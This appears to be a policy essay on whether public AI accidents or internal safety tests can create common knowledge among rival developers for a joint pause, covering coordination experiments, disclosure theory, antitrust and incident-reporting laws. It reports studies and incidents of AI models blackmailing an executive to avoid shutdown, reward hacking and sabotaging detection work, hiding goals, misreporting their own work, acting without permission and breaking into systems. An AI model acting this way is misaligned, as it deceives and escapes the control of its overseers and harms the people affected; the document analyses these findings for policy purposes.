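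*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) reports a field experiment in Mexico that compared public and private delivery of the same message. Arias worked with UNESCO on an audio soap opera that discouraged violence against women. The community loudspeaker in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small town in Oaxaca, broadcast it to the part of the town within earshot, where some households were also invited to hear it at a community meeting. Hills blocked the sound from reaching other households, and Arias invited a random selection of these households to listen privately on a CD.

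In a survey of 340 people, those in the area with the public broadcast were more likely to reject violence against women and to support gender equality. The CD had no detectable effect, even though listeners heard that citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. This suggests that telling people privately what others think may have little effect. The comparison between the two areas relied on terrain rather than random assignment, but Arias found that their residents were similar in other respects.

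The broadcast also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which Arias had not expected. If an AI accident had the same effect, more developers might agree that AI was dangerous while becoming less hopeful that anyone would stop building it. Under the payoffs in the earlier table, that loss of hope could be enough to keep each company building.

### When publicity made little difference

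Publicity had a much smaller effect in an experiment reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). The experiment modelled an attack on a currency, in which traders profit from selling it only if enough others sell too. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions of 15 players each, with 345 students in total. Players chose between option A, which paid a fixed 20 or 50 points, and option B, which paid Y points if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer players were needed. In most sessions, when Y was 40, at least ten of the 15 had to choose B for it to pay.

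In the public sessions, everyone saw Y. In the private sessions, each player saw a different number, drawn at random from within 10 points of Y. In theory, when everyone sees Y, all choosing A and all choosing B are both equilibria for a wide range of Y, so the group's behaviour should be hard to predict. With private numbers, there is only one equilibrium.

Players behaved similarly in the public and private sessions. Most chose A when their number was low and B when it was high. In the most common set-up with a safe payoff of 20, groups began to succeed with B when Y was about 40 in public sessions and about 44 in private ones. Across all the set-ups, public information lowered this threshold by 2.45 points, which made a successful joint move 3.1 percentage points more likely. The effect was in the direction Chwe's argument implies, but it was tiny compared with the increase from 15% to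 85% among the butchers and bakers.

The word "private" meant different things in the two experiments. A baker with private knowledge could not tell whether the butcher had heard anything. In the currency game, a player who saw the number 60 knew that Y was between 50 and 70 and that everyone else's number was between 40 and 80. The players also made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned after every round how many had chosen B, so they could learn from experience what the group would do. Rival developers facing their first serious warning shot could not.

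The currency experiment therefore weakens the case for publicity most when all the rivals have similar evidence and know that the others have it. If every leading developer runs similar tests on similar models, and they all know this, they may learn little more about each other from an accident. The experiment is less relevant when a rival may have no evidence. Before Anthropic disclosed its models' three intrusions in July 2026, its competitors were more like the butcher who may not have heard the price.

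Players may fail to coordinate even when the payoffs are common knowledge. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments with a new one. All used a stag hunt, an assurance game in which two players do best if both choose the risky option. Players did not always choose it, but they did so more often when it was "risk dominant", meaning it was the better choice for someone who thought the other player equally likely to choose either option. Still, some groups did badly when it was risk dominant, and others did well when it was not.

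With the payoffs in the earlier table, pausing and continuing rank exactly equal by this standard for a company that knows AI is dangerous. An accident that makes winning alone look even slightly worse would therefore make pausing the better choice. The stag hunt results suggest that this would make a joint pause more likely but wouldn't guarantee it.

### What vividness adds

An event can be vivid without being public. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of residents who look through gaps in their curtains and each see someone vandalising the courtyard. The vandalism is hard to miss, but no resident knows that the others are watching. A safety tester who sees a model lie about its work is in a similar position. Managers at a rival company won't learn of the lie just because the tester finds it memorable.

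An event can also be public without being vivid. In one experiment, announcing the price of hot dogs over a loudspeaker got most people to cooperate. Everyone there could be sure that the others had heard. By contrast, any rival can read test results on a company's website, but it may doubt that the other rivals have read them, or that anyone senior at those companies has.

If a failure is so dramatic that nobody in the industry could plausibly have missed it, each developer can assume that the others know about it without watching them find out. People also keep talking about it, so anyone who missed it at first will soon hear. A vivid event can therefore become common knowledge through ordinary news and conversation, without the kind of public announcement that a dull event would need.

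Apple relied on a widely seen event when it introduced the Macintosh computer in 1984. Customers were reluctant to buy a new kind of machine unless others did, because software and accessories would otherwise be scarce. Pinker describes the commercial Apple ran during that year's Super Bowl, in which a woman throws a hammer into a giant screen in front of a hall full of drone-like people. The commercial didn't show what the computer could do, but millions of people saw it and knew that millions of others had too.

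Vividness can also help people choose between equilibria. Pinker imagines two friends, James and Charlotte, who agree to meet for coffee, but James's phone dies before they settle on a café. Either of two cafés would suit them both. If one café has recently been in the news, that may be enough to bring them both there. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

Alder and Birch have a similar problem after an accident, because it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to continue. The accident could make pausing stand out and give them an obvious moment to do it. But they are already continuing, and people often coordinate on whatever they did before. A frightening event may not overcome that tendency unless it also points to something specific to stop, such as deploying the kind of AI agent that failed.

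Vivid events also make a danger seem more likely, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. In "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how it can spread alarm through a society. When a few people express alarm about a risk, others take it as evidence and repeat it, which makes the risk come to mind more easily for everyone else. Some people join in because they fear looking callous or ignorant. Activists, politicians and companies can start such a cascade deliberately or keep one going.

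Kuran and Sunstein worried that cascades would lead governments to spend heavily on minor risks, and they wanted civil servants to be better protected from sudden public demands. Cascades also pose a problem for coordination among rivals, because companies may express concern partly to protect their reputations, which makes their statements weaker evidence of what they believe. If Birch called for caution after a vivid accident, Alder might not be able to tell whether Birch was worried or only protecting its reputation. A cascade can therefore make it common knowledge that everyone has expressed alarm, but not that anyone will act on it.

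In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Many warning shots would fit this definition. Birkland found that focusing events could bring a problem to a legislature's attention, but what happened next depended heavily on who was ready to use the opportunity. After each earthquake, an organised group of scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes pressed for better preparation. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress concentrated more on relief for the victims.

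Attention does not last. If negotiators start designing a joint pause and a way to verify it only after an accident, legislators may have moved on before they finish. A less dramatic accident might lead to more restraint if the terms were already written.

### From crowds to a few developers and governments

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online volunteers and residents of one small town. A handful of companies and governments, with expert staff and a great deal at stake, would decide whether to pause advanced AI development.

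Coordination is probably easier with fewer decision-makers. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments by John Van Huyck and others in which pairs of players reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 reached it only after they had seen coordination succeed in other versions of the game. Two or three leading developers might therefore manage a joint pause that a crowded industry could not.

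A small, close-knit industry may also rely less on accidents to create common knowledge. Chwe notes that news travels slowly through groups in which people's friends are mostly friends with each other, because the same people keep hearing it. But members of such groups know more about what the others have heard. If the safety staff of rival companies mostly know one another, a worrying result that circulates among them could come close to common knowledge without reaching the newspapers. The currency game would then be a better guide than the loudspeaker experiment, at least for those staff, though their chief executives would still not learn what the other chief executives knew.

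Vivid events probably have less effect on experts' beliefs about the danger itself. A developer with thousands of test results has less reason to revise its estimate because of one dramatic failure, especially if its engineers already understood the flaw. But the developer still has to predict how rivals, investors, customers and regulators will respond, and some of them will take the failure much more seriously than its engineers do. Even a company that learned nothing technical from an accident might expect new rules or lost sales, and expect its competitors to anticipate them too.

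Public events also make it harder for people to pretend not to know something. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which participants sang an Adele song to a panel of judges on video. All the singers knew that the judges were watching. Those who believed the judges knew that the singers could see them were much more embarrassed than those who believed the judges did not know. An executive who has read an alarming internal report can carry on as though it did not exist, even if a few outsiders suspect that it does. After an accident that everyone saw, an executive who carried on would do so in front of people who all knew that the executive knew. If the company lost staff or public trust as a result, it would gain less from continuing alone.

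The experiments also didn't test whether people would agree on what an event meant. A high price for hot dogs meant the same thing to every butcher and baker, and the players in the currency game all knew exactly how Y affected their payoffs. An AI accident could be as public and vivid as the Super Bowl and still leave developers unsure how their rivals had interpreted it.

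## What internal test results tell a developer and its rivals

Internal testing at one developer can change what a rival does only if five steps succeed. The test has to detect the problem, the developer's leaders have to accept the result, and the developer has to disclose it. The rival then has to believe the result and expect other developers to believe it too. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the rest, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A widely reported accident largely avoids the first three steps, because people can see the failure whatever the developer decides.

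### What tests have found

Anthropic published one of the best-known findings of this kind, "Agentic Misalignment", in June 2025. Its researchers put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the models to do anything harmful. The team tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models misbehaved when they faced only a threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their goal and the company's plans.

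Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails placed the shutdown and the affair close together and left the model few ways to protect its goal except blackmail. A model trained on a lot of fiction might have continued the story as a thriller would. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human-like intentions.

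Anthropic's researchers conceded much of this, saying that they had deliberately limited the models' options and that putting the important facts side by side might have made blackmail unusually salient. They added that they knew of no such behaviour in real use, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. But they thought similar situations would become more likely as companies used AI agents more widely. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was not.

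This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. It isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The gap between the two figures is also a problem for anyone running tests, because a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test will look safer than it is. An artificial test can therefore miss a danger as well as exaggerate one.

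Five months later, Anthropic researchers published a study that stayed closer to real training. "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) examined reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it. For example, a program can quit before the checks that would expose its errors run, so the grading software records a pass. The researchers trained a model on documents describing such tricks, then on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models, choosing ones where the tricks would work.

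As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for catching reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to look well behaved while hiding other aims. Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some agentic tasks, so a developer that tested only conversation would have missed the problem.

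This experiment was also partly artificial, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked tasks that rewarded them. But the sabotage did not depend on a scenario that left the model no better option.

By 2026 some of the evidence came from outside the companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models while testing their hacking skills. In some cases a model tried to set up false identities online or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Rivals should find the institute's findings easier to believe because it is a government body with no product to sell. But without the number of runs, it is hard to tell from the count of 19 how often models take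 such actions.

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions also made this kind of behaviour harder to dismiss as fiction, because the models had broken into real companies. Public failures can therefore make earlier test results more credible.

### Acting on a result inside the company

Internal tests can lead a developer to cancel a model shortly before its release. In September 2026 OpenAI was days or weeks from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not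 done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision the same day.

OpenAI based its stated reasons on its own tests, not on an accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal evidence can therefore lead a company to give up a release it was about to profit from. It probably helped that OpenAI had an earlier model to judge this one against and already had procedures for stopping a model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Managers will find it easier to accept an unwelcome result if they have agreed beforehand what it would mean.

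But the decision was connected to public events. Zeff places it after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face attack and the company's own test evidence as reasons for taking more precautions. It is hard to know whether the same results would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra a year earlier. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about results that companies act on than about results they ignore, so one cancelled release is weak evidence of how often bad results lead to restraint.

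The restraint was also narrow, since OpenAI gave up a release but kept developing AI. Zeff reports that the company turned to the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to *AI #195*, an issue of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

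A rival may have seen the cancelled release more as an opportunity than a reason to stop. Both faults were in one model, and a competitor whose own tests found neither could conclude that OpenAI simply had a training problem. The competitor had learned that OpenAI would hold back a model it judged faulty, but had no assurance that OpenAI would hold back the next one.

### What silence means

Companies can have good reasons to keep test results private, since details of a weakness may help attackers and details of a model may help competitors. But a rival that hears nothing still has to judge whether the company found a problem.

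The economist Paul Milgrom showed in "Good News and Bad News" (1981) how buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. Suppose buyers know that every seller has information about its product and could prove it. Sellers with the best news disclose it. Those with the next best news then disclose theirs so that buyers don't assume it is worse, and so on. Eventually buyers assume the worst of any seller that stays silent.

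This reasoning fails when outsiders do not know whether there is anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye explained in "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985). Suppose half of all developers have run a certain test, 30% of those got an alarming result, and only those with clean results publish them. The silent group consists of the 50% that never ran the test and the 15% that got an alarming result, so the chance that a silent developer is hiding an alarming result is only 15/65, or 23%. If everyone knew that all developers had run the test, it would be 100%. As long as developers choose their own tests, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company with a bad result from one that never ran the test.

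### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A company that discloses its internal test results has a credibility problem. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) called the leading laboratories "lousy messengers" on AI safety, though he thought it would be foolish to ignore them.

A warning about a model can also advertise it. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A competitor could take this as a sign of danger or of a very capable product. A warning may also help a company by leading to rules that hold its rivals back.

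How much these motives matter depends on how often Birch thinks Alder would raise a false alarm. Suppose Birch initially puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 30%, as in the mail game, and thinks Alder would publish an alarming result 90% of the time if it were. If Alder would publish one only 3% of the time when AI was safe, seeing the result raises Birch's estimate to 93% (0.27/0.291). But if contrived tests or commercial motives would lead Alder to publish one 30% of the time when AI was safe, Birch's estimate rises only to 56% (0.27/0.48).

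With the payoffs in the earlier table, a company that is sure its rival will pause gains 1 by pausing too if AI is dangerous and loses 2 if AI is safe, so it should pause only if it thinks the chance of danger is above two-thirds. Birch would pause in the first case and continue in the second, even though Alder published the same result in both.

Birch might continue even if it trusted the result. Suppose Alder is certain of the danger but thinks there is only a 40% chance that Birch has believed its warning. Alder will pause only if it is at least 50% sure that Birch will too, so Alder continues. If Birch expects this, it also continues.

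A developer can reduce the first of these doubts by testing its rivals' models as well as its own. The blackmail experiment covered models from most of the leading companies, and Anthropic released the code, so a sceptical rival could run the scenario itself rather than take a competitor's word for the results. Rivals cannot check results this way when they concern a model that its developer has never released.

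### Anthropic's delay and its rivals' response

Two months after OpenAI held back a product, Anthropic held back part of its development. On 30 November its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to make the model better aligned and to protect its weights, the files that anyone would need to run a copy. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects.

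*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay passage in which Amodei says that the delay was proactive and did not follow any incident or credible suspicion of one. The delay is therefore a good example of restraint without a public accident, at least on his account. However, it came after months of public concern, including over incidents at Anthropic itself. Amodei also justified it by a higher standard of safety, not by a particular test result. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was not yet satisfied with its own safeguards, but did not get a finding they could check against their own models.

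Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He used a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. He thought the figure was slightly too low, but it is small because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued.

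Amodei also committed Anthropic to a trial of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He suggested that legislation could require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

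| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
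| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods have limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, so they could share its mistakes. Lifland's figures for waiting periods also assume that developers apply them throughout the period of rapid progress, and he stresses how uncertain the figures are.

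Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead, even if a delay of that length hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. In that case, a company that holds back alone loses ground and the danger remains, much as the earlier table describes.

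The commercial cost may have been smaller than this implies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, but investors did not panic. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups were uneasy about the idea of slowing down after the two companies' earlier pledges.

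Rivals had little chance to match the delay in its first weeks, because Amodei did not announce it until November 30. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

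The next day, the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reported in *AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced delays to their next models. The headline raised the possibility that they were also seeking monopoly profits. But Lotz dates OpenAI's training delay to September. A Chinese developer that relied on the newspaper would have overestimated how much its American rivals were holding back that day, and might also have doubted their motives.

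Amodei has a different theory of how one company's restraint spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. This could work even if rivals don't believe Anthropic's evidence of danger, because they only have to want the same recruits. It seems better suited to practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing more about safety, than to giving up months of development.

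Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic can set this example only while competing to build superintelligence, and that competing leads others to race as well. Its rivals can see both its caution and its speed, and may respond more to the speed.

### Why rivals cannot simply talk

Private conversations could settle some of these doubts, but they are legally risky. US antitrust law lets a company slow down for its own reasons but generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

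The plaintiffs say that the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They also cite the employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. Their evidence includes the kind of public assurance that could lead companies in an assurance game to expect each other to hold back.

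A safety motive might not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. The case against the AI companies could still fail, because companies that publicly express similar views have not necessarily agreed to anything. But a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting even if they expect to win in court.

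Anticipating the problem, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

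Hawley's concern is reasonable, because a waiver broad enough to cover an agreement on release dates could also help companies protect their profits. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk gives a public accident an advantage over internal evidence. Companies that see the same accident on the news can each decide to stop without contacting one another, and similar decisions are not by themselves an illegal agreement. A company that learns of a danger through a private test has to tell its rivals. Publishing the result is probably legally safer than arranging a meeting, but it only works if the rivals believe the result.

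### Earlier warnings, repeated trials and causes

A good test is usually better than an accident for understanding the danger itself. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the model reached the public. In the reward hacking experiment, the researchers watched misbehaviour appear during training and saw that it began when the model learned to cheat. An accident may come too late for the developer to change course easily, and a serious one may harm people before the developer can fix the fault.

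Researchers can also repeat a test and change one thing at a time. In the blackmail experiment, they could remove only the threat of replacement and count how often the model still misbehaved. The Hugging Face attack had several possible causes, including the impossible tasks and the hole in the test environment. To learn how much each one mattered, investigators would have to turn the incident into a test by recreating it safely and running it many times.

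MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the model misbehaved more widely because it had learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. They were able to test this by repeating the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Cheating alone was therefore not enough to produce most of the wider misbehaviour, and the learned association mattered a great deal.

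Evidence this specific could help rivals agree on what went wrong, which they could not do after the Hugging Face attack. But it can also weaken the case for stopping. A developer that can trace most of a problem to the wording of its training instructions will probably change the wording and continue, and it will expect its rivals to do the same.

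## How internal evidence can become common knowledge without an accident

In the classroom example, one student's remark was enough to make it common knowledge that the instructor would be late. A private test result could become common knowledge the same way, without an accident, if someone announced it to every rival at once and they all believed it. Regulators, outside testers and the companies themselves have tried to spread such evidence, with uneven results.

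### Reports to regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets exact deadlines. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* give the American deadlines.

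| Rules | Deadline | What a developer must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
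| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Any of these events, if the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, which must protect confidential information |

Developers would not have to report most of the test results described so far. Under SB 53, they must report a model's deception of them only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out, which excludes experiments like the one on blackmail. According to the state, even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The threshold is high because the law treats a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than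 $1 billion of damage. The European category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks broad enough to include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The American thresholds may change. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before its own models escaped, but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer and colleagues also want to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, in a study of how California should carry out the law (2026, *Trust but Verify*).

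Suppose Alder has an incident that does meet the threshold, and reports it on time. Alder and the state both know about it, and each knows that the other does. The state may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. But the report is exempt from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, so Birch doesn't learn about the incident.

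If Birch has had a similar incident and reported it too, the state knows that both companies have seen the danger. But by Aumann's test, nothing has changed for the companies, because each still cannot rule out that the other has seen nothing. If there are several regulators, perhaps none of them has both reports. New York can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk, so one company's report might go to a federal agency and the other's to Sacramento.

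A regulator that held both reports and had the power to stop both companies could order them to stop, and then neither would have to guess what the other would do. SB 53 doesn't give California that power, but the state could announce what it knows. From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies involved.

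How much the summary would help depends on how much detail it gives. Suppose there are five developers, and the summary states only that two of them each reported an incident. Alder filed one report and knows that one of the other four filed the second. If each is equally likely to have filed it, there is a 25% chance that it was Birch, but Alder needs to be at least 50% sure that Birch will pause. The other incident may also have been about something else. A summary that described the danger would help much more, even without names, because all five developers would learn about it from the same document, though it might still come up to a year late.

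The law keeps some of the most useful evidence private. Large developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, and they can do so confidentially, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. They must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. Rivals can therefore read about a company's released models, but not about the internal model it is using to build the next one. The secrecy has a good reason, since developers would probably report fewer incidents if they expected competitors to read their reports.

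### Tests by rivals and governments

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Both published their results on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes.

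Rivals have less reason to doubt these results than a company's warning about its own model. Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by ranking a competitor's model above its own. The two companies published on the same day, so each knew that the other had seen both sets of results, which made the findings close to common knowledge.

Neither company announced that it would delay or withdraw a model as a result. OpenAI said GPT-5, released earlier that month, was better in some of the areas Anthropic had tested, but it had built GPT-5 before the results came out. The findings were mixed and concerned models that people had been using for months, so they gave neither company much reason to stop. Testing each other's unreleased models would be more informative, but it would give each company an early look at its rival's next product.

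A government institute can test unreleased models without showing them to competitors. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tested. The institutes published their findings after OpenAI had released o1.

The following year, the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told OpenAI about two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and described them publicly in September 2025. The test clearly led OpenAI to make a repair, but its rivals read about the flaws only after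 they had been fixed, when there was nothing left to respond to.

The same institute also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that, under a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. DeepSeek could easily have seen them as part of a trade dispute, and it released its next model, V3.2, two months later. So a government institute may be a neutral source for two American companies but not for an American and a Chinese company.

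The 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are closer to the kind of evidence that could support a joint pause, because they concerned misalignment and the same outside source reported on both companies. If an institute tested every leading developer's next model and published all the results on the same day, it would have an effect similar to the loudspeaker in the butcher and baker experiment. The developers would have to give the institute access and let it publish results that might delay their products.

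### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement, posted on both companies' websites (Anthropic, 2026), that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models at the time. Before publishing the statement, they told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

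Both companies also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had planned to switch several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027. The new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

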